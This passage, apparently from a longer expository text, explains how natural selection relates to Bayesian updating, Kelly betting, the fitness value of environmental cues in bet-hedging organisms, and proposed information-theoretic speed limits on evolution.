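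In *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, Campbell (2016) answers him by name and calls the selection formula "clearly an instance of Bayes' theorem". He thinks people are reluctant to say so because they habitually treat probability as a property of human belief. In his account, the versions of a gene in a population are competing hypotheses, and the evidence is the proportion of each that reaches the next generation.

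Campbell's best illustration is a device that Francis Galton built for a lecture in 1877. Beads in a top compartment show the distribution of a trait among parents. They fall into a second compartment, where a curved partition removes the less fit, and the survivors fall into a third, which shows the next generation. Statisticians have since used the device to demonstrate Bayes' rule. This shows only that selection and Bayesian updating share the same arithmetic, which Frank had never denied. Campbell concedes that pointing out the Bayesian form does not produce a new formalism. He hopes to get one from the free energy principle, a theory in which organisms act to reduce surprise, but he works out no prediction for any population.

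Frank has since drawn a closer algebraic parallel between selection and Bayesian updating, though without moving closer to Campbell's view. In his 2018 paper, he replaces relative fitness with likelihood divided by its average, and in his 2025 paper, he derives Bayesian updating as a special case of the Price equation. In this view, selection and inference are both ways of accounting for changing proportions, and neither is a form of the other.

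Frank observed in 2012 that Bayesians usually measure an update by D(posterior||prior), whereas selection raises mean log fitness by the larger Jeffreys divergence. This shows a difference in purpose. The learner could also calculate a Jeffreys divergence, which after heads is 0.078 bits, the amount by which her new beliefs would improve her average log likelihood for the toss she has just seen. That improvement is of no use to her because the toss is over. A population can benefit from being better suited to the conditions it has just been through, but only if those conditions return.

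### When fitness can be a likelihood

The labels start to matter when there is more than one environment. Suppose one type of plant leaves 8 seeds in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and another leaves 5 in each. Dividing by 10 turns these numbers into the learner's two hypotheses, with a wet year counting as heads. The divisor may differ between wet and dry years, since only relative fitness matters.

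A third type might leave 9 seeds in wet years and 6 in dry ones. Whatever we divide the seed counts by, its two probabilities must add up to more than those of either rival, so the three types' totals can't all equal one. This happens because a plant can do better than its neighbour in every kind of weather, while a hypothesis that makes one result more probable has to make another less probable.

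In *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Nihat Ay and Michael Harré derive the general necessary and sufficient condition for fitnesses to be likelihoods. They study a game in which an agent's strategies meet an opponent's actions, but the algebra is the same for types and environments. Some mix that includes every environment must give all types the same average fitness. Equivalently, no type or mixture of types can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one.

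The bacteria fail this test because two gene copies are better than none with the drug and no worse without it. They would still fail if the copies were a burden, so that without the drug bacteria with zero, one and two copies left 4, 2 and 1 offspring. An equal mixture of bacteria with zero and two copies would average 2.5 offspring in either environment, against 2 for bacteria with one copy. Failure is normal when types outnumber environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that payoffs drawn at random almost never meet the condition if an agent has more strategies than its opponent has actions.

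Adding an outcome that never happens restores the match between selection and Bayesian updating. Dividing the seed counts by 15 gives the type with 9 and 6 seeds probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two kinds of year. The type with 5 and 5 seeds gets a third for each kind, and its remaining third goes to the imaginary outcome. The update then works in every real year. But averaging as the prior predicts now includes an outcome that can't occur, so the average divergence over real years no longer has to equal the mutual information.

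The cap of log₂(1/q) still holds, because it doesn't require probabilities, and Shalizi notes that all but one of his main results would carry over to other multiplicative updates if the accumulated score per round converges. But we can no longer interpret the winner as the best description of the environment. The plant with 9 and 6 seeds takes over because it makes more seeds, so its success isn't evidence that it matches the weather better.

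Frequency-dependent fitness causes a different problem. Repeated evidence favours the same hypothesis each time, so a learner's beliefs can't cycle. Rock-paper-scissors populations do cycle, even in a constant physical environment, because each type's success creates the conditions for the type that beats it.

Mutation can give a population a gene that none of its ancestors had. Bayesian updating cannot add a hypothesis in this way, because a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero however strong the evidence. Mutation between existing types is easier to model in Bayesian terms, because statisticians already have methods for tracking a quantity that may change between observations. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) argues that treating selection with mutation probabilistically would let the two fields merge their computational tools.

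Finite populations also drift. Suppose a population has ten plants, five each of two equally fit types, and each plant in the next generation of ten descends from a parent picked at random. Chance alone produces an average D(new||old) of 0.077 bits, slightly more than the learner expects from a toss of her coin. Statisticians have a similar problem when they approximate a posterior with a limited number of random samples, but unlike a small population, they can draw more.

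Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also obtain a new result by taking the match literally. An agent in a game normally scores a strategy by its expected payoff. They instead treat the payoffs as counts of the opponent's actions and score the strategy by the log likelihood of those counts. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gets 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a defector gets 5 and 1. If the opponent cooperates with probability c, cooperation leads defection by:

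−2 ln c − ln(1 − c)

Both logarithms are negative, so the lead is always positive, and it never falls below 1.91. Defection dies out even though its payoff is always higher. In every two-player game, a strategy that strictly beats all the alternatives also dies out, including cooperation in games where cooperating is best for everyone. The paper therefore warns against treating the Bayesian score as the better one.

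The result is about an agent planning its moves, not about organisms, and it depends on a score that omits the number of orders in which the counted actions could occur. If we add 20 to every payoff, which makes no difference to the original score, and then include that number as a factor, defection again scores highest for some values of c. The paper proposes using Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, to distinguish agents that use the Bayesian score from those that use expected payoffs. Beliefs cycle under both scores. With the Bayesian score, every cycle takes the same time however extreme the starting beliefs, while with expected payoffs the cycles lengthen as beliefs approach certainty.

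## A gambler at the races: log growth and the cost of wrong odds

When a gambler reinvests her winnings, her wealth multiplies from race to race, as a lineage does from generation to generation. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out how fast her wealth can grow.

Two horses, A and B, race each other repeatedly, and A wins three times in four. The track pays 2 for 1, so a dollar on the winner comes back as two dollars and a dollar on the loser is lost. Before each race the gambler stakes all her wealth, split between the horses in fixed proportions. If she bets on both horses, she risks only part of her wealth, because equal bets always return exactly what she staked. A gambler who puts 75% on A and 25% on B, for example, risks half her wealth on A and keeps the other half.

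Putting everything on A gives the highest expected wealth, which grows by 50% a race. After ten races, her expected wealth is 58 times her starting sum. But she has a 5.6% chance of having 1,024 times that sum and a 94.4% chance of having nothing, and if she keeps betting this way she is certain to go broke eventually.

For any other split, her wealth after many races is her starting sum multiplied by one factor per race, which is twice the fraction she bet on the winner. The logarithm of her wealth is therefore a sum, and by the law of large numbers its average increase per race settles at the expected value:

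growth = Σ true(i) × log₂[ 2 × bet(i) ]

If one gambler's growth rate is higher than another's, the logarithm of the ratio of their fortunes keeps rising in the long run. With probability one, the gambler with the higher rate eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. The winning long-run strategy is therefore to maximize expected log wealth rather than expected wealth.

Kelly showed this only against rivals who also bet in fixed proportions. In 1961 Breiman studied two other goals: reaching a target sum in the fewest races, and having the largest fortune after a given number of races. The log bettor does best at both as the target or the number of races grows. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988) extends the long-run result to markets with any pattern of returns, provided the investor maximizes expected log return at each stage, given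 what she knows at that point.

### What wrong odds cost

Separating the factor of 2 and then adding and subtracting the logarithm of the true probabilities gives:

growth = 1 + Σ true(i) × log₂ bet(i)

= 1 − Σ true(i) × log₂[ 1/true(i) ] − Σ true(i) × log₂[ true(i)/bet(i) ]

= 1 − entropy of the true odds − D(true||bets)

The 1 is the growth rate of a gambler who always knows the winner and doubles her money every race. The entropy, 0.811 bits here, is the growth lost because the race is unpredictable. The last term is the growth lost by betting in the wrong proportions, and it is zero only when the bets match the true probabilities.

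| Bets on A and B | Expected wealth after one race, from $1 | D(true‖bets), in bits | Growth in bits per race | Wealth from $1 if A wins 75 of 100 races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | $1.00 | 0.189 | 0 | $1 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | $1.25 | 0 | 0.189 | about $480,000 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | $1.40 | 0.133 | 0.056 | about $47 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | $1.45 | 0.325 | −0.136 | less than one cent |

The gambler who bets 95% on A has the highest expected wealth in the table, but she is almost certain to lose nearly all her money.

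For the bacteria, KL divergence measured how far a population had moved. These gamblers never change their bets, so here D(true||bets) measures how badly the bets still fit the true probabilities. The gambler with the 0.9 and 0.1 split loses 0.133 bits in every race for as long as she keeps that split.

The result extends to other payouts if the track takes no cut. A payout of 4 for 1 implies a probability of one quarter, and in general the reciprocals of the payouts form a distribution, which we can call the track's odds. Growth is then:

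D(true||track) − D(true||bets)

This is the formula for progress toward a target, with the true odds as the target, the track's odds as the starting point and her bets as the end point. She makes money only to the extent that her bets are closer to the true odds than the track's odds are. The first term doesn't depend on her bets, so she should still bet the true probabilities whatever the payouts. As Kelly put it, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!"

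### The value of a tip

Kelly's real interest was communication. Shannon had proved that a noisy line can carry messages almost without error up to a certain rate, but only with suitable coding. Kelly wanted to know whether that rate meant anything without coding, so he imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries race results, sometimes wrongly, while the track is still taking bets.

After receiving a tip, the gambler faces a race with new probabilities, and the decomposition applies to them. Her best growth rate is 1 minus the entropy of the winner given that tip. Averaged over tips, this is 1 − H(winner|tip), where H is entropy, and without the wire it was 1 − H(winner). The wire therefore raises her best growth rate by:

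H(winner) − H(winner|tip)

which is the mutual information between winner and tip. Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives the same proof and notes that the increase can't exceed the capacity of the wire.

For example, if the tip names the winner 80% of the time, whichever horse wins, it names A in 65% of races, and A wins 92.3% of those. When the tip names B, A's chance of winning drops to 42.9%.

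| Tip | How often | Growth if she keeps betting 0.75 and 0.25 | Growth if she bets the new probabilities | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.65 | 0.463 | 0.609 | 0.146 |
| "B" | 0.35 | −0.321 | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Average | | 0.189 | 0.401 | 0.212 |

The gain from each tip is D(posterior||prior), the distance her beliefs moved, because her old bets matched the prior and the posterior gives the true odds for that race. The tip that names B is worth more than the other, although it leaves her with almost no profit, because it stops her from betting heavily on a horse that will probably lose.

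She gains the full 0.212 bits only if she knows how reliable the tip is. If she trusts it too much and always puts 95% of her money on the horse it names, her growth falls to 0.076 bits a race, less than half of what she would earn by ignoring the tip. The 0.212 figure also assumes that the track takes no cut. With payouts of 1.8 for 1 on each horse, she does best to hold some money back, and the same tip raises her best growth rate by 0.196 bits.

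### Many gamblers in one pool

Now let the gamblers bet against each other. The track collects all the stakes and divides them among the bets on the winning horse, so every dollar on the winner earns the same payout. A gambler's new wealth is her old wealth, times the fraction she bet on the winner, times that payout. When we divide by everyone's total wealth, the payout cancels:

new share = old share × bet on the winner / average bet on the winner

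The average is weighted by wealth. This is Bayes' rule, with each gambler as a hypothesis, her share of the wealth as its prior and her bet on the winner as its likelihood. Three gamblers who start with equal wealth might do as follows:

| Races | Wins for A | Share of the 0.75 gambler | Share of the 0.9 gambler | Share of the 0.5 gambler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.349 | 0.419 | 0.233 |
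| 4 | 3 | 0.438 | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.971 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

A statistician who gave the three splits equal priors would have computed posteriors equal to the gamblers' shares of the money. None of the gamblers has learned anything, since all three still bet exactly as they did at the start. But the distribution of money has changed, and this has moved the pool's odds, which are the wealth-weighted average of the bets. As the 0.75 gambler's share grows, these odds approach her own and her growth rate falls toward zero. Her total growth is limited by the same log₂(1/prior) cap that applies to a hypothesis.

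Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that the match holds in markets where traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens. They also simulated 100 traders with equal starting wealth and random fixed beliefs about an event with a true probability of one half. After 15 rounds in which the event happened 10 times, the distribution of wealth among the traders almost exactly matched the posterior of a Bayesian who had started with a uniform prior. The price also stayed very close to the event's observed frequency so far.

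Many gamblers stake only part of what Kelly's rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as following the rule in full with a belief between one's own and the market's. When all 100 simulated traders staked a fifth of the full amount, the price kept changing, as though older results counted for less and less.

If all the gamblers are wrong, the pool ends up like the learner whose two hypotheses about her coin were both false. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that in a market of equally patient log bettors, the trader whose beliefs are least wrong ends up with nearly all the wealth, and prices stay wrong permanently.

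### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that none of this tells a person how to bet. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 article, he conceded that the log bettor would almost surely beat someone who followed their own tastes for risk, but he did not think this was a reason to give up those tastes. As Ross (1999) summarizes the dispute, making log growth a standard of rationality amounts to calling every other preference irrational.

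The objection is right, as our gambler with the 0.9 and 0.1 split shows. Suppose her satisfaction grows as the square root of her wealth, so that quadrupling her wealth doubles her satisfaction. Her split is then the best one for her, however many races she bets on. Over 100 races, it gives her almost eight times the expected satisfaction of betting 0.75 and 0.25, although there is a 98% chance that the other split would leave her richer.

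Her expected satisfaction comes mostly from very lucky runs. The chance that A wins a fraction q of N races shrinks roughly as 2^(−N × D(q||true)), while the payoff from such a run grows with N. The runs that contribute most to the square-root bettor's expected satisfaction are those in which A wins 90% of the time, though the chance of A winning at least 90 races in 100 is only about 1 in 7,000. Eden, L. Samuelson and Steiner (2025) prove a general version in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. Over a long horizon, an investor whose attitude to proportional gains and losses doesn't depend on her wealth bets as Kelly's rule would recommend for distorted odds. The distortion is optimistic if she cares most about large fortunes and pessimistic if she fears ruin.

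This limits what we can infer from D(true||bets). A gambler who loses 0.133 bits of growth a race would place the same bets whether she wrongly believes that A wins nine times in ten or knows the true odds and likes risk.

Samuelson also argued that no series of bets, however long, guarantees the log bettor a larger fortune. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly betting but agrees on this point. In 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage, Kelly's rule turned $1,000 into a median of $17,269, but one run ended with $18. Staking half as much gave a lower median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145.

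### Who ends up with the money

The reply to Samuelson asks which bettors will hold the wealth after many races, rather than what a bettor should want. Each gambler's share depends on her bets, not on her reasons for them. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, report that when traders follow fixed rules for saving and betting, the market selects the rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share. A trader follows such a rule if she bets the true probabilities and saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else. The square-root bettor may be satisfied with her choice and still end up with a negligible share. This explains why log growth matters in a population where nobody is trying to maximize it, though it doesn't refute Samuelson.

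The reply depends on gamblers reinvesting their winnings and on the contest lasting long enough. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximize his expected winnings. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* warns that, with risky investments, the contest may need to be very long.

All the gamblers must also face the same races. If a million people each put everything on A at a separate track, with independent results, about 56,000 would still have money after ten races, and the group's total wealth would have grown about 58-fold. A million people betting 0.75 and 0.25 would have increased theirs only about ninefold. The first group would still go broke eventually, but a larger group would take longer. The distinction between shared and independent outcomes also matters for organisms that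 hedge against the weather, which affects a whole population at once.

Saving makes the most difference. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley consider traders who choose how much to save and can buy a claim on every possible outcome. If total resources stay within fixed bounds, attitudes to risk no longer affect who survives, so even the square-root bettor can last if her beliefs are right. Survival depends on an index:

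log(discount factor) − D(true||belief)

The discount factor is the weight a trader gives to next period's satisfaction relative to this period's. A trader who wrongly thinks A wins 90% of races but has a discount factor of 0.99 scores −0.148 bits. One who knows the true odds but has a discount factor of 0.90 scores lower, at −0.152 bits, so the more patient trader ends up with the money despite the wrong belief.

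## Seeds that read a rain cue: the fitness value of information

A desert annual germinates once, and if too little rain follows, it dies without setting seed. If all of a plant's seeds sprouted in the same year, one drought could end its line. Many desert annuals avoid this by leaving some seeds dormant for a year or more, although these seeds miss the rain in good years. Biologists call this strategy, in which a parent produces offspring of different kinds so that some will suit whatever weather comes, bet-hedging.

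These plants are in much the same position as Kelly's gambler, and a cue that helps predict rain is like a tip on a horse. Because the whole population faces the same weather, the lineage with the highest average log growth takes over in the long run.

It is uncertain how often wild plants and animals hedge. In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) report that the amount of variation in the best field studies agrees with theory, but that it is often hard to tell whether the variation is random or a response to cues. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) describes confirmed cases in the wild as elusive. It also argues against using long-run growth as the measure of success, because a lineage with a high growth rate can still die out in a run of bad years.

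### Hedging between two kinds of year

The model of Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues has two kinds of year and two phenotypes, meaning forms that an organism can develop into. Each seed commits to one form before the weather is known, and then leaves this many offspring:

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Wet type | 5 | 1 |
| Dry type | 1 | 3 |

Suppose half of all years are wet, in no predictable order. A lineage of only wet types averages three offspring per plant, the highest average possible without a forecast, and grows by 1.16 bits a year. If 62.5% of its seeds become wet types and the rest dry types, the average drops to 2.625 offspring, but growth rises to 1.31 bits a year, the maximum without a forecast. After ten wet and ten dry years, the mixed lineage would be more than seven times as large as the all-wet one.

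Now give all the seeds the same forecast. The fitness value of this information is the increase in the best possible growth rate. Equivalently, it is the largest cost in growth that selection would let the plants pay for the ability to detect the cue and respond to it. For forecasts that are equally reliable in wet and dry years, the results are:

| Reliability of forecast | Wet types after a "wet" forecast | Wet types after a "dry" forecast | Mutual information with the weather, in bits | Best growth, in bits per year | Value of forecast, in bits |
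|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 | 1.307 | 0 |
| 70% | 97.5% | 27.5% | 0.119 | 1.426 | 0.119 |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 0.531 | 1.758 | 0.451 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1.953 | 0.646 |

The 70% forecast adds exactly as many bits of growth as it carries about the weather. The better forecasts add less than they carry.

### When a bit of information is worth a bit of growth

To explain the difference, Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues introduce imaginary specialists that survive in only one kind of year. If a wet specialist leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and a dry specialist leaves 3.5 in a dry one, a real wet type does exactly as well as a mixture of 5/7 wet specialists and 2/7 dry specialists. The mixture averages 5 offspring in a wet year (5/7 of 7) and 1 in a dry year (2/7 of 3.5). A real dry type is equivalent to a mixture of 1/7 wet specialists and 6/7 dry ones.

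Each real type is therefore already a split bet on the weather. By mixing the types, a lineage can place any share of its bets on wet years between 1/7 and 5/7. Kelly's decomposition of a gambler's growth then applies. If p is the probability of a wet year, growth without a forecast is:

p log₂ 7 + (1 − p) log₂ 3.5 − H(weather) − D(weather||bets)

where H is entropy. The last term is zero if the lineage can bet the true probabilities, which it can when p lies between 1/7 and 5/7. This is the region in which hedging pays. Outside it, the best a lineage can do is produce only one type, and the last term measures the growth it loses because it can't bet more heavily on the likelier weather.

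With a forecast, the entropy becomes the average uncertainty that remains, and the divergence becomes an average over forecasts. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives:

value = mutual information − [ average D(weather||bets) with the forecast − D(weather||bets) without it ]

The value of a cue therefore equals its mutual information with the environment if the lineage can match its bets to the true probabilities both without the cue and after every possible cue. In general, the mutual information is an upper bound on the cue's value, because the bracket can't be negative. This is because seeds without a forecast could place the average of the bets that informed seeds place, and averaging never increases the divergence from the weather's true probabilities. The theorem assumes that the whole population gets the same cue and that one year's weather doesn't help to predict the next.

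The 70% forecast moves the chance of a wet year from 50% to either 70% or 30%. Both are within the range of bets the plants can make, 1/7 to 5/7, so the plants can use all of the forecast's information. After a "wet" forecast that is 90% reliable, they would do best to bet 90% on wet, but even a population made up entirely of wet types only amounts to a 71% bet. A perfect forecast carries 1 bit of information but is worth only 0.646 bits to the plants. They lose the other 0.354 bits because they don't have the specialists.

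A cue's fitness value can exactly equal its mutual information with the environment, which is surprising because mutual information doesn't depend on how many offspring an organism leaves. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues illustrate this with ten equally likely environments in which only a matching phenotype survives. Without a cue, only one tenth of the population can match the environment and survive. A cue that provides 1 bit of information narrows the possible environments to five, so one fifth survive, and doubling the number of survivors adds 1 bit to log growth.

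### Bits about rain that are worth nothing

Where 90% of years are wet, plants without a forecast do best as wet types only. The same 70% forecast now carries 0.044 bits about the weather. After a "dry" forecast, the chance of a wet year is still 79%, which is above 5/7, so the plants still do best as wet types only. The forecast has zero value because it never changes what they should do.

The forecast is useful only when its reliability exceeds 78%, because a "dry" forecast then lowers the chance of a wet year enough that including some dry types helps. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only 0.158 bits, though it carries 0.469 bits of information. Where a mixture of types is best even without a cue, any cue that changes the odds has some value because it also changes the best mixture.

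Biologists have long had a related objection to mutual information. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that the timing of sunrise on Mars carries as many bits as the timing of sunrise on Earth, although hardly any species on Earth has a use for it. The forecast in the rainy region has no value either, even though the plants' survival depends on the rain it predicts, because information adds to fitness only by changing an organism's choices.

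### More kinds of weather than kinds of plant

*On the fitness of informative cues in complex environments* (Mafessoni, Lachmann and Gokhale, 2021) is about plants with fewer phenotypes than kinds of year. In one hypothetical example, a season may have no storm (a drought), one storm or two. A germinating seed leaves 4 offspring if there is one storm, but only 1 if there is a drought or if a second storm damages the seedlings. A dormant seed counts as 2 offspring in any year.

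Suppose half of the seasons have one storm, a quarter have none, and a quarter have two. A perfect forecast then carries 1.5 bits. But 0.5 bits only distinguish seasons with no storms from seasons with two, and the seeds should stay dormant in both. At most 1 bit can therefore affect growth. With these offspring numbers, the forecast is worth 0.415 bits.

Mafessoni and colleagues show that the limit on a perfect cue's value always falls by the entropy among environments that share a best phenotype. Such overlap is probably normal, because, as *Stochastic and Information-thermodynamic Structures of Population Dynamics in Fluctuating Environment* (2017) notes, organisms usually have far fewer possible phenotypes than there are states of the environment.

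Greater uncertainty can also reduce the number of phenotypes worth producing. Suppose each specialist thrives in one environment and dies in all others, while a generalist does one tenth as well as the matched specialist in every environment. Once there are more than ten equally likely environments, a lineage without a cue grows faster by producing only generalists than by hedging among specialists. Mafessoni and colleagues conclude that cues may be worth less to organisms in complex environments, even though there is more to predict.

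They also think the limit is useful in practice, because we can calculate it from the environment alone, without measuring fitness. In a hypothetical case modelled on a marine midge that times its emergence by the moon and the time of day, they estimate that this timing is worth at most about 5 bits per life cycle. This estimate assumes a narrow window for successful breeding, and the midge's actual benefit could be much smaller.

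### Years that resemble the year before

When weather tends to persist from one year to the next, a seed can inherit useful information. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, analyse this for organisms that survive only if they match their environment, so every survivor's type records last year's weather. If wet and dry years are equally common but each year has a 90% chance of being like the one before, the best strategy is for 90% of offspring to copy their parent's type and a random 10% to switch, which matches the rate at which the weather changes.

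Inheritance reduces the uncertainty about each year from 1 bit to 0.469, so it is worth 0.531 bits. The 70% forecast now adds only 0.044 bits of growth instead of 0.119, because most of its information duplicates what the seed inherited.

A cue can add little in a slowly changing environment. If each year has a 99% chance of being like the last, only 0.081 bits of uncertainty remain, and even a perfect forecast can't increase growth by more than that. A sensor that reduces growth by more than this would be worse than switching at random. In 2005, Kussell and Leibler studied populations in fluctuating environments. Rivoire and Leibler note that when the environment changes very slowly, growth can be calculated even if the wrong type survives, because each environment lasts long enough for one type to take over.

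A cue's value also depends on when it arrives. When successive years have similar weather, next year's forecast carries information about this year's rain, but it comes too late to affect this year's germination. Rivoire and Leibler show that the value of a cue in persistent weather is its directed information, which counts only the information available at the time of germination. This is generally less than the mutual information between the complete records of forecasts and weather.

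### When each seed reads its own cue

Kelly's gambler receives one tip and applies it to all her money, but seeds may each sense the soil separately and make separate mistakes. In that case, the value of the cue to the population can exceed the mutual information between one seed's cue and the weather.

Suppose again that wet and dry years are equally common and each year is independent of the last, but now each seed reads the weather with 70% reliability, independently of the others. If each seed follows its own reading, 70% of the population matches the weather every year. The population then grows by 1.595 bits a year. The readings add 0.287 bits of that growth, more than twice the 0.119 bits of information that any one seed has about the weather.

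Seeds hedge when they make their errors separately, because some of them are then suited to the weather every year. If they all shared a wrong forecast, they would all make the same mistake in the same year. Rivoire and Leibler prove that when mismatches are fatal, the value of a cue that individuals read separately is at least the mutual information between the environment and one individual's reading. It can't exceed the mutual information between the environment and the signal that all individuals are trying to read. In this example, that signal is the weather itself, so the upper limit is 1 bit.

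They also find that individuals may not need to do any Bayesian calculation. If one of two environments occurs 10% of the time and the sensors are wrong less than 10% of the time, each individual does best to treat its reading as perfectly reliable. The population then responds optimally, even though no individual weighs its reading against how common each environment is.

### The fewest bits for a given growth rate

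We can also ask how little information is enough to reach a given growth rate. We can calculate this minimum with rate-distortion theory, which Shannon developed to find how far a message can be compressed if some errors are acceptable. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes how the theory applies to organisms, where the severity of an error is measured by how much it reduces log growth.

For the plants with equally common wet and dry years, the 90% forecast carried 0.531 bits of information and gave 1.758 bits of growth a year. Another cue can give the same growth with only 0.513 bits. It forecasts a wet year 56% of the time and is right in 85% of those cases, while its "dry" forecasts are right 94% of the time. This cue makes fewer of the mistakes that lose the most offspring. Being a dry type in a wet year reduces a plant's offspring from 5 to 1, while being a wet type in a dry year reduces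 them only from 3 to 1.

The best cues for these plants raise growth by as much as the information they carry, up to 0.239 bits. Beyond that, each further gain in growth requires more information than the last, until a perfect forecast carries 1 bit and raises growth by 0.646 bits.

*Information and fitness* (2007) calculates such a curve for organisms that adjust the expression of a gene to their surroundings. An organism that can only switch the gene on or off grows slightly more slowly, on average across many conditions, than one with finer control. In an example based on growth with and without an external sugar, going from one bit of information to two raises the growth rate by about 1%. The paper argues that selection could favour even this small gain on quite short time scales. *Subjective Distortion* (2026) extends the general method to cases in which the penalty for an error depends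 on the previous choice.

### Bits without a forecast

A population can carry information about its environment even if its members sense nothing, like the bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. In *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) model a population whose members switch between two phenotypes while the environment switches between two states. They measure the mutual information between an individual's phenotype and the current environment.

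Chatterjee and colleagues also define a normalized fitness, which is zero if phenotypes are independent of the environment and one if every individual always has the better phenotype. In the symmetric version, where the two environments are equally common over time and so are the two phenotypes, normalized fitness and information rise together. When 60% of individuals match their environment, normalized fitness is 0.2 and the information is 0.029 bits. At 80%, the figures are 0.6 and 0.278 bits, and a perfect match takes 1 bit. Fitness therefore rises most per bit when there is little information. More generally, they show that more information means higher normalized fitness as long as the overall shares of the phenotypes and environments stay fixed.

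If those shares can change, the two measures can move in opposite directions. In another version of the model, cells are either dormant or growing, and an antibiotic kills the growing ones. As the drug becomes deadlier, mutual information rises, normalized fitness rises and then falls, and the population's actual growth rate falls throughout. The cells switch between phenotypes at the same rate whether or not the drug is present, so the extra bits come from the drug killing growing cells, not from the cells responding better to it.

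## A genome that gains information and loses it to mutation

The desert annuals could produce only two types of seed, but in a real genome mutation constantly produces new variants. The human genome has about 3 billion sites, each holding one of four nucleotides, so specifying every site would take about 6 billion bits. Selection shapes only part of that sequence, because differences in survival and reproduction are limited and mutation keeps undoing selection's results.

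Biologists have asked since the 1950s how quickly selection can change a genome, and since the 1960s they have expressed the answer in bits. Estimates range from a fraction of a bit to ten thousand bits per generation. Part of the disagreement is about biology, but much of it arises because researchers count different things.

### The one-bit limit

J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical population genetics, was the first to calculate a limit on the speed of evolution. A new version of a gene can replace an old one only if its carriers reproduce more, which implies extra deaths among carriers of the old version, according to a review essay in Inference. Haldane called these extra deaths the cost of selection. A species can replace only so many deaths per generation, so its reproductive capacity limits how fast it can evolve.

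The simplest calculation assumes that the old version lowers fitness by a small fraction s. When the new version has frequency p, selection removes a fraction s(1 − p) of the population each generation, and p rises by s × p(1 − p). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the removals per unit rise in p, which are 1/p. Adding these up from a starting frequency q to a complete takeover gives ln(1/q). If q is 1/100, selection has to remove 4.6 times the population size in total. This total doesn't depend on the strength of selection, because weaker selection only spreads the same deaths over more generations. 4.6 nats is 6.64 bits, which is also Kimura's measure of the genetic information in this takeover.

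According to Kimura, selection can add at most 1 bit of information per generation, if a generation is the time in which the population can double. No type can then more than double its share in one generation, so a takeover that adds 10 bits needs at least ten generations.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit, which he published in 1995 and meant to cover sexual species too. He measures information in bodies and behaviour rather than in DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection then makes all eyes blue, the species gains 1 bit. It also gains 1 bit if the variation in body weight around an average of 50 kg falls from 10 kg to 5 kg.

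Worden's limit is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation for a species with n offspring per pair. With 16 offspring, two of which survive, this gives 3 bits. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* notes that this limit applies to the whole species, not to each couple. The blog post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, divided among all the variants under selection. Worden concludes that the human brain has gained very little new design information in the past 2 million years compared with what the mammalian brain already contained.

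The limit applies only to long-run averages. Worden gives the example of moles in which a gene has switched off eye development but left the instructions for building eyes intact. Their descendants could recover this complex organ within a few generations.

### MacKay's faster genomes

In 1999, David MacKay reached a very different result, which Worden's paper tries to rebut. MacKay's genomes have G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation if new variants come only from mutation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if they come from recombination, which shuffles the genes of two parents. Worden estimates that G is around 10⁸ for humans, which would give about 10,000 bits per generation.

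The square root comes from the standard deviation in the number of good sites. Genomes with 10,000 sites set at random have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50, which is half the square root of 10,000. Keeping the better half of the genomes raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 sites. The survivors vary less than their parents' generation did, but recombination restores much of the variation, so selection can produce similar gains again. Without recombination, the variation soon runs out, and further gains depend on new mutations.

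MacKay counts each good site as one bit, which differs from measuring KL divergence. Forty more good sites raise the chance that any one site is good from 50% to only 50.4%, which gives a divergence from a random genome of 0.46 bits over all 10,000 sites. But the divergence grows roughly as the square of the increase in that chance. In a very large population where recombination fully shuffles the sites, ten generations raise the chance to 54% and the divergence to 46 bits. The average gain is 4.6 bits per generation, and the rate is still rising. MacKay's count therefore overstates the early gains, but he was right that recombination can raise the gain above the one-bit limit in his model.

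Worden objects that only a privileged observer could tell which sites are good. He also calls additive fitness absurd. A protein's function depends on how its amino acids fold together, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if any of its enzymes fails, so fitness should at least multiply across genes rather than add.

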